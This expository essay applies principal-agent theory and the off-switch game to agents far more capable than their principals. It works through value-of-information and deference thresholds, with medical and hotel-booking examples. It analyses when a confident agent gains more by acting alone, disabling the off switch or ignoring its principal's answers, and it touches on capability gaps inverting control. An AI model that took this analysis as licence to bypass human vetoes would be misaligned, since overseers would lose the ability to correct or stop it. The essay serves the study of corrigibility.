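# When a Far More Capable Agent Gains from Engaging with a Weaker Principal

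## Agents that outclass their principals, and the choices open to them

An agent decides or acts on behalf of a principal, as managers do for a company's shareholders and estate agents do for home sellers. The agent usually has some advantage, since otherwise the principal would hardly need an agent. When that advantage becomes very large, it is less obvious that the agent still gains, by its own standards, from consulting the principal, informing it or letting it decide. The agent might do better alone.

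A specialist treating a patient is a familiar case of an agent more capable than its principal. The specialist knows the drugs, can read the scans and has the authority to prescribe. Ge, Godager and Wang (2022), in *Exploring physician agency under demand‐side cost sharing*, credit the economist Kenneth Arrow with describing this imbalance of information as a fundamental feature of the market for medical care. But the patient knows more about what she wants from treatment, and specialists can be surprisingly bad at guessing it.

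Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, followed patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer at ten Dutch expert centres. After a first consultation and use of an online guide, 22 of 59 patients preferred a different treatment from the one their oncologist favoured. Ten of the 59 wanted supportive care, with no treatment aimed at the cancer, and nine of those ten had an oncologist who favoured chemotherapy. The nine-in-ten figure probably overstates the problem, because clinicians were unlikely to offer the guide to patients who clearly needed supportive care alone. Even so, only 3% of clinicians surveyed had expected patients to depart from their preference more often.

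In a smaller Italian study, *Mind the gap* (Tentori, Pighin and colleagues, 2018), ten urologists estimated how much weight their own prostate cancer patients gave to eight features of treatment. Ten architects, who had never met the patients and knew little more than their ages, made the same estimates. The average rank correlation with the patients' real weights was 0.33 for the urologists and 0.29 for the architects. With only 20 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the urologists, but even with their medical expertise they did not know much about what their patients valued.

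The gap between patient and specialist has limits, though. A patient can get a second opinion, notice that a treatment is failing, or leave. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because the principal can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the power back. Rost argues that all of this requires minds of roughly comparable ability, and warns that a radical gap is likely to invert the relationship, because the agent understands the principal much better than the principal understands the agent. Economic models of agency seldom cover this case. In these models, the agent typically has private information or hides its effort, but the principal reasons at least as well as the agent.

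### Knowledge, reasoning and power

An agent can know more than its principal, reason better, or be able to do more. It may have one of these advantages without the others, and theorists model them differently.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models knowledge as observations. The world is in one of several states, and each party receives an observation whose probability depends on the state. A party knows more when its observation narrows down the state further. At the extreme, one party's observations are redundant, meaning that they add no information about the state once the other party's observation is known. A patient who has read only the specialist's own summary of her scan has redundant observations about the tumour, but her observations about what she could bear are not redundant. The "state" can include the principal's preferences,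 so an agent with far better instruments may still lack a crucial observation.

Reasoning enters as a rate of mistaken choices. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a model in which an agent unsure of the principal's preferences may act, shut down, or propose an act and wait, describe a human who approves an act worth U to her with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

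β measures how unreliable she is. When β is near zero she almost always chooses correctly, and as it grows her choices become closer to random. With β = 1 she approves an act worth 3 about 95% of the time, and with β = 10 only about 57%. For any given β, she makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. This assumption is generous, since people facing high stakes are often distressed and rushed. Graus and colleagues cite research in which patients forgot up to 80% of what clinicians told them.

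An agent's power can be modelled as the set of acts available to it, which Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) call reach in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They illustrate its effect with two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs and goals and open any box whose expected payoff is not negative. Alice can get at three boxes. Bob can get at those three and two more, with expected payoffs of 2.5 and 5. If every box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns about 0.67 per box on average and Bob earns 1.9, and the difference is due entirely to reach. Herrmann and colleagues note that greater reach can also do damage, because the extra acts may include much worse ones.

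An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler cannot judge when to use it. The argument would fail for an adult with a physical disability. She also depends on the car but can judge its driving well, so a principal's lack of power is no reason to doubt her judgment.

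### Belief and expected utility

Most of the models rest on expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, a probability function assigns a number to each possibility, and the theory holds that one should choose the act with the highest probability-weighted average. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write this for an agent serving a user as

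EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a),

where θ is what the user really wants, b(θ) is the probability the agent gives to it, and U(θ, a) is how good act a would be in that case. The sum runs over every θ the agent considers possible.

Suppose a specialist is choosing between chemotherapy and supportive care, and wants what is best by the patient's own standards. In this example, with invented numbers, supportive care has a utility of 0, while chemotherapy has a utility of 6 for a patient who puts survival first and −8 for one who puts comfort first. Experience with similar patients gives the specialist a prior belief, held before any new evidence arrives, that this patient puts survival first with probability 0.7. The expected utility of chemotherapy is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.8, so on the prior alone the specialist should choose it.

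Then the patient asks whether she could stay at home throughout. Suppose 20% of survival-first patients and 80% of comfort-first patients would ask this. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the evidence, giving 0.14 for survival and 0.24 for comfort, and rescales them to sum to one. The probability of "survival first" drops to about 0.37, which is the specialist's posterior belief. Chemotherapy now has an expected utility of about −2.8, so the specialist should choose supportive care.

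The Stanford entry lists goods that resist comparison among the theory's main challenges, along with infinite value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. For example, a patient may be unable to say how many weeks of life would make up for a month of nausea. Using the values 6 and −8 assumes that the patient can make this comparison.

### Asking, informing, deferring and acting alone

Go back to the specialist before the patient has spoken. Four moves are open:

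```
Specialist leans towards chemotherapy, unsure what the patient wants
|
+-- ACTS ALONE: starts chemotherapy
|
+-- ASKS: which matters more, survival or comfort?
|     +-- patient answers --> specialist chooses
|
+-- INFORMS: explains what the scan shows
|     +-- patient's belief changes --> someone still has to choose
|
+-- DEFERS: proposes chemotherapy and waits
      +-- patient agrees  --> chemotherapy goes ahead
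      +-- patient refuses --> no chemotherapy
```

An agent asks when it gets information from the principal but makes the decision itself. It defers when it proposes an act and lets the principal approve or stop it. If a patient always knows what she wants, asking and deferring have the same result. She gets chemotherapy only if she wants it, and the expected utility is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2.

Now suppose a patient is so unwell that she misjudges her own priorities 40% of the time. If the specialist asks and she answers "comfort", the answer is too weak to overturn the prior, and chemotherapy still has the higher expected utility. The specialist therefore ignores the answer, and the expected utility stays at 1.8. If the specialist defers instead, the patient's veto is binding even when she is mistaken, and the expected utility falls to 0.7 × 0.6 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 8 = 1.56.

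Informing means telling the principal something the agent knows, and it also differs from deferring. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator on the floor cannot see. The retrieval is worth 430 to her on a sound shelf and −840 on a bad one, and she puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so if the robot defers without telling her about the bracket, she will approve a retrieval that leads to an accident. Tong calls the robot's request asking, but it is deferring in the sense above. Approval from someone who lacks the crucial fact is worth very little, although part of the problem here is that the model lets the robot proceed or consult but not cancel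 the retrieval.

An agent acts alone when it carries out a single act without giving the principal a chance to answer. It may still defer on other acts. An agent disengages when it adopts a standing policy of no longer asking, informing or deferring. The difference matters because principals respond to policies. For example, a surgeon who makes one emergency decision without consent keeps her patients, but she would probably lose them if she never consulted anybody.

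An agent also may not do what it judges to be right. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios for AI agents, tests models both on judging proposed actions and on carrying out tasks. In its tests, every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging.

### What engagement has to earn

Asking, informing and deferring are all forms of engagement, and one comparison applies to each of them. Engagement pays when

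corrections + returns > delay + mistakes + lost options,

with every term measured in the agent's own utility.

Corrections are the errors that the agent would make alone but avoids by engaging. For the specialist with a clear-headed patient, they come to 4.2 − 1.8 = 2.4. If the specialist were already 99% sure that the patient put survival first, they would shrink to 0.08, and even a slight delay would outweigh them. High stakes can make engagement valuable again. If unwanted chemotherapy were worth −800 instead of −8, the same 99%-sure specialist would have to withhold chemotherapy for safety's sake, and a reliable answer would be worth 5.94. A knowledgeable agent has fewer errors left to correct, but they may be serious.

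How far greater capability can reduce an agent's uncertainty is open to dispute. Dong and colleagues hold that without outside input, no agent, however capable, can resolve a request such as "book a flight to London", which leaves out budget and departure time. They are right, but the agent can sometimes get that input without asking the principal. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that can search old orders, emails or notes for the missing detail, and an agent that searches better would presumably have to ask less often.

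Returns are whatever the principal gives or withholds depending on whether the agent engages, such as payment, resources, permission, or a decision not to shut the agent down. A fee the agent would receive anyway does not count.

Among the drawbacks of engaging, Wang and colleagues count each period in which a task stays unfinished, the interruption when a question reaches a person, and the person's time in answering. Searching also uses resources, which the agent may save by asking. Delay can matter a great deal. In the Dutch study, the typical pause for reflection was four days, and clinicians expected about one patient in six to live no more than three months. Mistakes are cases in which the agent would have been right and the principal's input makes the outcome worse. Lost options are acts that were possible before the agent engaged but not afterwards, as when a patient becomes too weak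 for chemotherapy while she thinks it over.

### Agents that share the principal's goal, and agents that do not

What an agent gains from engaging with a weaker principal depends on what the agent wants. In the models of Garber and colleagues and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent has the same goal as the principal and receives the same payoff, though it may be unsure what the goal requires. Such an agent values payment only as a means of serving the principal, so its reason to engage is almost entirely that the principal can correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the agent's incentive to defer depends on its uncertainty about what the human prefers and on how effectively the human chooses according to those preferences, both of which a capability gap can reduce.

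Most human agents only partly share the principal's goal. Health economists commonly write a doctor's objective as W(π, B), where π is the doctor's profit and B is the patient's health benefit. A broader version, W(π, U), replaces health with the patient's overall utility, including the money left after paying for treatment. Ge and colleagues tested this distinction with 202 medical students in China, whose choices determined their own earnings, the money for a real patient's treatment, and the cash the patient received. They found strong evidence that the students cared about the patient's cash as well as her health.

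An agent's bias, written b, is the distance between the act it wants and the act the principal wants in the same situation. If a doctor would like to give eight sessions of a treatment and the fully informed patient would want five, b is 3. Bias gives the principal a reason to discount what the agent tells her, especially when the message is cheap talk, meaning that it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Bias can also cancel out the agent's advantage in knowledge. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Bob gets a useful hint about what a box contains, but his payoff is either 4 more or 3 less than Alice's. Alice does better to open the box herself, without any hint, than to leave the decision to him. An agent in Bob's position may have to accept limits, or prove itself, before the principal lets it decide anything.

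An agent with an unrelated goal gives no weight to the principal's welfare. It can still gain from asking her questions if she knows facts relevant to its plans or if her answers help it predict what she will do. It has no reason of its own to care whether she approves, so it defers to her only for what it gains by doing so. Rost's inversion is most serious here, because a principal who cannot monitor the agent or revoke its power has little to withhold. She may still have reason to deal with it. Herrmann and colleagues point out that Alice could sensibly delegate even to a Bob who tries to minimise her payoff, if his worst option for her is better than her own best option. This does not settle whether such an agent would want anything from Alice in exchange. Designers who prefer not to depend on that aim for corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown.

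## Asking the principal: the value of information and its price

If asking the principal does not itself reduce the agent's utility, an agent that maximises expected utility cannot expect to lose by asking, however much it already knows, because it still makes the decision itself. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, and philosophers usually name the theorem after him. But Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson had proved it in 1931, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version.

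### Good's theorem

Write P(e) for the probability that the agent will hear answer e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once it has heard that answer. Before the agent asks, the expected utility of a is the average of EU(a | e) over all the possible answers. An agent that chooses now therefore expects

max over a of [ Σ P(e) · EU(a | e) ],

while an agent that asks first expects

Σ P(e) · [ max over a of EU(a | e) ].

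Let a* be the act that looks best now. The agent can still choose a* after hearing any answer, so the best act at that point is at least as good as a*. Averaged over the possible answers, the expected value of choosing after asking is therefore never smaller than the expected value of choosing now. It is larger if some possible answer would make another act better than a*. Otherwise the two are equal, and asking is worth nothing.

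Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, prove this more briefly by noting that an average of maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average. Pettigrew gives a numerical example. Someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her in any weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Suppose she can find out, for free, whether it is raining.

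| | No rain (probability 2/3) | Rain (probability 1/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Best act for each answer | 10 | 8 | 9.33 |

Without asking, she stays in and gets 8. If she asks first, she expects 9.33, so the answer is worth 1.33. But on a windy day she will correctly learn that it is not raining, go out, and get 6 instead of 8. The theorem covers only her expected payoff before she hears the answer.

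Asking is "free" only if it leaves the agent with the same available acts and does not change the results of any of them. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which a test fails this condition. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and he lights it to check that it is dry, which uses it up.

The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone, and a transparent box holds $1,000. She offers the agent a look inside the closed box, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. An agent that follows evidential decision theory declines, because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking, and taking both is evidence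 that the closed box is empty. Such cases require someone who can predict the agent well, which a much weaker principal probably can't do.

The proof does not depend on whose welfare the utilities measure, so it also applies to an agent whose goals are unrelated to the principal's.

### The value of Alice's answer

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for a traveller called Alice. Rob wants what is best for her but is unsure what the booking is worth to her, and considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. Not booking is worth 0.

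If Rob books at once, the expected utility is 10, the midpoint of the range. If Rob asks first and Alice answers truthfully, there is a 60% chance that she wants the hotel, and booking it is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise Rob does nothing, which is worth 0. The expected utility of asking is 0.6 × 30 = 18, so her answer is worth 18 − 10 = 8.

We can also get the 8 by calculating the expected loss that asking prevents. Without asking, Rob has a 40% chance of making a booking that Alice doesn't want, and she loses an average of 20 when he does, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8. The value of a truthful and complete answer is always the probability that the agent's default choice is wrong, multiplied by the average loss when it is wrong.

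Suppose Rob is more optimistic and thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once gives an expected 40 and asking first gives 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the answer is worth only 0.5. The chance of a mistake has fallen from 40% to 10%, and the average loss from a mistake has fallen from 20 to 5. Both are a quarter of what they were, so the answer is worth a sixteenth as much. An answer that might be false would be worth even less, but asking would not lower the expected payoff of an agent that is free to ignore the answer.

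### How quickly the value falls

In the second version Rob's range is just as wide as in the first, so Rob is no better informed. To see what knowledge does, suppose that the agent's belief about an act's value U follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is the agent's best estimate, and s measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. If m is above 0, the agent's default is to act, and a perfect answer saves it from the cases in which U is negative. Writing U as m + sz, where z is a standard normal variable, and averaging the loss −U over those cases gives

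value of a perfect answer = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point, so Φ(−m/s) is the probability that acting is a mistake. With m = 1 the formula gives these values:

| s | Probability that acting is a mistake | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 |

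Halving the agent's uncertainty reduces the value of the answer by a factor of about 20, and halving it again reduces the value by a further factor of about 2,400. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same quantity for their off-switch game with a perfectly rational human. It falls to zero as s approaches zero, and it also falls as m moves away from 0 in either direction. When m is negative, the agent does nothing by default, and the answer protects it from missing a good act.

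These figures show that asking is worth little to a well-informed agent when it already thinks the act is clearly good. Asking is worth more when the decision is close. When m = 0, the value of a perfect answer is about 0.4s, which is still 0.1 at s = 0.25.

To see how much close decisions matter overall, imagine an agent that faces many possible acts, whose true values follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent's estimates leave an uncertainty of s, the average value of a perfect answer across all these decisions is

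0.40 × (1 − √(1 − s²)).

This comes to 0.053 at s = 0.5 and 0.013 at s = 0.25. Halving the uncertainty now cuts the value to about a quarter, a much smaller drop than in the table. A knowledgeable agent should therefore ask much less often than an ignorant one, but it can still gain noticeably from asking about the few decisions it finds close.

### The cost of asking and the stopping rule

Answers are rarely free. As Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, remarks, nobody thinks you should ponder for long before braking at a red light. Pettigrew's treatment of costs is simple: subtract whatever the evidence costs from what it is worth, and compare the result with doing without it. If c is the cost of a question, in the agent's own utility, the agent should ask when

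s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s) > c

and otherwise go ahead on its own judgment. With m = 1 and c = 0.01, an agent should ask as long as s is above about 0.58. Below that it already knows enough.

For a series of questions, a better rule is to keep asking as long as some plan for further questions is worth more than its expected cost. Stopping when the next question alone is worth less than it costs can be too early. Suppose the hotel is worth 10 to Alice unless she both has an early meeting across town and hates taxis, in which case it is worth −8. Rob gives each of these an independent probability of one half. If it learns only that she has an early meeting, the booking is still worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, so Rob books anyway. The same is true if it learns only that she hates taxis, so each question alone is worth nothing. Together the two answers are worth 2, because they let Rob avoid a loss of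 8 a quarter of the time. If each question costs 0.5, Rob should ask about the meeting and then, only if there is one, about taxis. The expected cost is 0.75, since Rob asks the second question only half the time.

The cost c includes the principal's time and the delay to the task, and it can rise with the agent's capability. Pettigrew counts whatever the agent could have gained by doing something else as an opportunity cost, and a very fast agent could do a lot in the hour that a person takes to reply. If it can do other work while it waits, the only loss is the delay to that task. The limit on the principal's attention is harder to avoid. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day for one person can ask her about only a few of them, so each question has to be worth more than the best question it displaces.

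High stakes work in the other direction. If every utility in a decision is multiplied by k, then m and s are too, and so is the value of the answer. The condition for asking becomes

k × [s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)] > c.

With m = 1, s = 0.25 and c = 0.01, the agent should ask once the stakes are about 5,600 times larger. This assumes c stays the same, which is reasonable for the few minutes a principal spends replying. But the harm from delay often grows with the stakes, as it does when a patient's cancer is advancing, and then higher stakes may not strengthen the case for asking.

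The normal distribution also gives very little probability to extreme outcomes, so it probably understates what an answer is worth in large decisions. Suppose an agent is 99.999% sure that an act is worth 1 but thinks there is one chance in 100,000 that it is worth −10,000. The act's expected utility is still about 0.9. A perfect answer would be worth 0.1, over 50,000 times more than in the last row of the table, even though this agent is surer that the act is good.

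### What the principal may know

All this assumes that the principal knows something the agent doesn't. If her observations are redundant, her answer is worth nothing, however high the stakes. Most obviously, she may know what she wants when the agent may not, as with the urologists' patients.

She may also know local facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an agent certain of its principal's preferences may still need her, because it may lack a key fact that she has and choose a course that she knows to be disastrous. For example, Alice may have heard that the hotel's lift is broken, which matters if she is travelling with her father in a wheelchair. Better access to data will probably close such gaps first, since the hotel could publish the fact or another guest could report it.

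The principal's future choices are a harder case. Rob's booking is wasted if Alice cancels the trip, and she may be the only one who knows she is considering it. A capable agent may learn to predict such choices by watching her instead of asking. But if she hasn't decided yet, there may be nothing definite to predict, and a question can prompt her to decide.

Questions of this sort can also change the preferences they are about, which strains the assumption that asking has no downside. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might alter Alice's preferences, and that Rob could even have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. For example, a question about a luxury hotel might make Alice want to stay in one. Good's theorem doesn't apply to such a question, and an agent could value asking it for reasons other than learning.

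### When a rational agent declines a free answer

Good also assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, that it can assign a precise probability to everything relevant, and that it is certain to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that AI agents may not meet these conditions, and that an agent that fails one of them can have good reason to turn down free, relevant information.

**Aversion to risk.** Some people give the worst possible outcome more weight than their utilities alone would reflect. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive gain in utility from better outcomes, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of getting at least that gain, and the function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility,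 while r(p) = p² describes a cautious agent.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give a case in which such an agent prefers not to know. It can have $1,000 for certain, or a random ticket from a lottery of 100. Ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay $2,000, and the rest pay $1,000. If the agent values money in proportion to its amount and r(p) = p², the lottery is worth

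0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1,

so it takes the certain $1,000. Now it can find out first whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the lottery is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the agent will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to taking the lottery, which the agent currently thinks is the worse option. It would pay up to $9.90 to stay ignorant.

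Designers might want an agent this cautious, since many people are sensitive to risk and, as Neth observes, might want AI agents to mirror their preferences. But the agent refuses to look only because it predicts that it will abandon its plan afterwards. As Campbell-Moore and Salow note, an agent that can settle on a plan and stick to it doesn't need to avoid evidence. It can look at the ticket and still take the $1,000. An advanced agent may be better than people at keeping to its plans, in which case this reason for refusing should seldom apply.

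**Imprecise probabilities.** An agent with very little evidence may have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Bradley and Steele describe two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. An urn is chosen by a fair coin toss and a marble is drawn from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

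Suppose the agent can first learn which urn the coin picked. That urn might hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so once the agent knows which one, the probability of black spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1. The bet could now be worth anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its lowest possible expected utility will refuse the bet and get 0. It can foresee this, so it would give up any amount of utility less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

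The result depends heavily on that pessimistic rule. Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive one, which rules out an option only if another is better according to every probability in the range. They prove that this rule may allow an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it to. An advanced agent will surely meet questions for which it has no precise probabilities, particularly in new situations, but its designers need not give it a rule that forces it to turn down answers.

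**Doubt about its own reasoning.** An agent may also worry that it will mishandle what it hears. In an example from Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased either way. If she sees the first toss land heads, she should think heads has a probability of 2/3 on the second. An even bet of $1 on heads is then worth 1/3 of a dollar. But there is some probability ε that she will overreact, become more than 90% sure of heads, and take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10. By her present standards that bet is worth −2. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth

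(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is negative if ε is above 1/7. Neth proves a general version of this. If an agent gives any probability at all to not updating by Bayes' rule, there is some decision in which it should refuse free information, provided that its errors are unrelated to which act is really best.

Of the three conditions, an advanced agent is most likely to fail this one. Neth points out that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and that any physical system can malfunction. But the theorem guarantees only that some such decision exists, and a small doubt usually makes little difference. If Ann puts ε at 1%, seeing the first toss is worth 0.31 instead of 0.33. The doubt matters more when the answer has little value. In the last row of the table above, even a perfect answer is worth only 0.0000018, so a 1 in 500,000 chance of misusing a partial answer and losing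 1 would outweigh the benefit of having it. An agent that knows a lot will often be in this position, and may reasonably choose not to ask minor questions.

These refusals are of limited importance because in each case the information leaves it uncertain which act is best. Suppose instead that Alice truthfully tells Rob whether the booking would be good for her. Rob then books if it would and does nothing if it wouldn't, which is at least as good in every possible case as either choice made without asking. Asking therefore cannot lead to a worse outcome, however cautious Rob is, and the same act is now best under every probability in Rob's range. Even if Rob reasons badly about everything else, it will choose correctly as long as it believes her. So Rob can often avoid the problem by asking "Shall I book this room?" instead of "Do you like sea views?"

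## Letting the principal decide: how reliable the principal has to be

Rob can also ask Alice "Shall I book this room?" and commit to doing whatever she answers. Rob is then deferring to her, and must follow her reply even if it thinks she is wrong. An agent that shares its principal's goal gains from deferring only if the principal's vetoes prevent more harm than they cause. How often the principal can be wrong before deferring stops being beneficial depends heavily on how sure the agent already is of its choice.

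### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to find out when a machine has reason to leave its off switch working. The agent is considering an act worth U to the principal. She knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it.

The agent moves first. It can act at once, which covers anything that bypasses the principal, including disabling the switch. It can shut itself down. Or it can tell her what it intends to do and wait, and she then either switches it off or lets it go ahead. Both of them receive the same payoff:

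| Agent's move | Principal would switch it off | Principal would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

The principal only has to judge the proposed act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she can't write down her whole utility function correctly, which is why the agent is uncertain about it. They also assume that she knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber and colleagues drop this second assumption.

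Waiting is useful only because the principal's choice depends on U. If a faulty switch instead turned the agent off 20% of the time, whatever it was about to do, waiting would be worth 0.8 times the act's expected utility. That is worse than acting if the expected utility is positive, and worse than shutting down if it is negative. An agent that regards its principal as a random hazard of this kind has no reason to give her a chance to intervene.

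### A principal who never errs

The deference value, written Δ, is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the agent's best choice without the principal:

Δ = EU(defer) − max[EU(act), 0].

Let q be the probability that the act is bad (U < 0), L the average loss if it is bad, and G the average gain if it is good. Acting at once has an expected utility of (1 − q)G − qL. A principal who never errs stops the act exactly when it is bad, so deferring has an expected utility of (1 − q)G. Deferring beats acting at once by qL and shutting down by (1 − q)G, and Δ is the smaller of these two amounts.

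Neither amount can be negative, and both are positive if the agent thinks the act might be good and might be bad, even if it is highly confident that the act is good. This is the first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In Rob's two hotel problems, Δ is 8 and 0.5, the same as the value of a truthful answer, because a faultless veto and a truthful answer lead to the same bookings.

An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring. If U is positive, waiting is at best as good as acting, and it costs the agent U whenever the principal presses the switch by mistake. If U is negative, waiting is at best as good as shutting down, and does harm whenever she mistakenly approves. With π for the probability that she lets the act go ahead,

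Δ = −U(1 − π) if U ≥ 0,
Δ = Uπ if U < 0.

Neither expression can be above zero, and when U is nonzero, each reaches zero only if she is sure to choose correctly. An agent that is certain of U is therefore willing to defer only to a perfectly rational principal, and even then it is indifferent between deferring and deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as a corollary of their theorem. The result depends only on the agent's confidence, so it also applies to an agent that is certain but wrong.

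### How many mistakes are too many

Real principals make two kinds of mistake: they let bad acts through and they stop good ones. Write d for the probability that the principal stops the act if it is bad, and f for the probability that she stops it if it is good. Deferring is then worth

(1 − q)(1 − f)G − q(1 − d)L.

Subtracting the expected utility of acting, (1 − q)G − qL, leaves qdL − (1 − q)fG. Deferring therefore beats acting alone when

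q × d × L > (1 − q) × f × G.

The left side is the expected loss that her vetoes prevent, and the right side is the expected gain that they destroy. An agent that leans against the act makes a different comparison, because its default is to do nothing. It should propose the act if (1 − q)(1 − f)G is greater than q(1 − d)L, so that the expected gain from good acts she approves exceeds the expected loss from bad ones she approves.

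Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, identified the five numbers in these conditions: the probability that the act is good, the average gain, the average loss, and the principal's reliability when the act is good and when it is bad. Unlike the original analysis of mistaken principals, their approach does not require the agent's belief to follow a normal distribution.

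If the principal makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate ε, then d = 1 − ε and f = ε, and the condition becomes

ε < qL / [qL + (1 − q)G].

Neth applies this reasoning to the more confident Rob, who thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Here qL is 0.5 and (1 − q)G is 40.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If Alice gives the wrong answer more often than that, Rob does better to book without consulting her. For the less confident Rob, whose range is −40 to 60, the limit is 8/26, or about 31%.

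Alice's answer could mislead Rob because the line garbles a "yes" into a "no", or because Alice lies, deceives herself about what she wants, or misleads him for strategic reasons. Neth concedes that an error rate above 1% may seem too pessimistic, but points out that a similar case exists for any error rate above zero, because Rob could be even more confident. With a range from −1 to 99, the limit falls to about one wrong answer in 10,000.

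The same thing happens with the normal distributions of the previous section, in which the agent's best estimate of the act's value is 1 and s measures its uncertainty:

| s | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.00018% |

No human principal is likely to meet the standard in the last row. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a related threshold for people who double-count information they share with an AI. Once the AI's capability passes that threshold, it does better alone than a person does with its help.

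Multiplying gains and losses by the same factor doesn't change how reliable the principal has to be, but increasing the possible loss relative to the gain does. An agent might be 99.999% sure that an act is worth 1 but see one chance in 100,000 that it is worth −10,000. Then qL is 0.1 and (1 − q)G is almost 1, so deferring is worthwhile as long as the principal errs less than about 9% of the time. This agent is more confident that its act is good than any agent in the table, but it can benefit from deferring to a far less reliable principal, provided that she would recognise the disaster beforehand.

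### When mistakes depend on what is at stake

The error rate ε is the same however large the gain or loss. That seems too pessimistic about the principal, since people rarely turn down something they badly want. The five numbers suffice only if the size of the gain or loss doesn't affect the chance of a mistake, although Wängberg and colleagues present them as sufficient for any pattern of errors. If the size does affect that chance, L has to be the average loss among the bad acts the principal would stop, and G the average gain among the good acts she would stop.

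This correction can make a large difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" principal, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, and use β to measure how unreliable she is. If Alice is like her, the more confident Rob gains by deferring as long as her β is below about 6.6. At that level she answers wrongly nearly 8% of the time, more than six times the limit for an Alice whose mistakes are random. But the good rooms she wrongly refuses are worth only about 8 to her on average, and she refuses a room worth 45 only about once in 900 times. Neth's 1.2% limit is therefore reasonable for errors caused by a bad phone line, but too strict for ordinary errors of judgment.

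For a noisily rational principal and a normally distributed belief with mean m and standard deviation s, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

Δ = s² × R − |m| × C.

C is the probability that the principal overrides the agent's default, and R is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with U. The first term is the benefit from her overrides being related to U, and the second is the loss they would cause if they were random. When m is 0, the second term disappears, so an agent with no leaning either way gains by deferring to anyone who is better than random.

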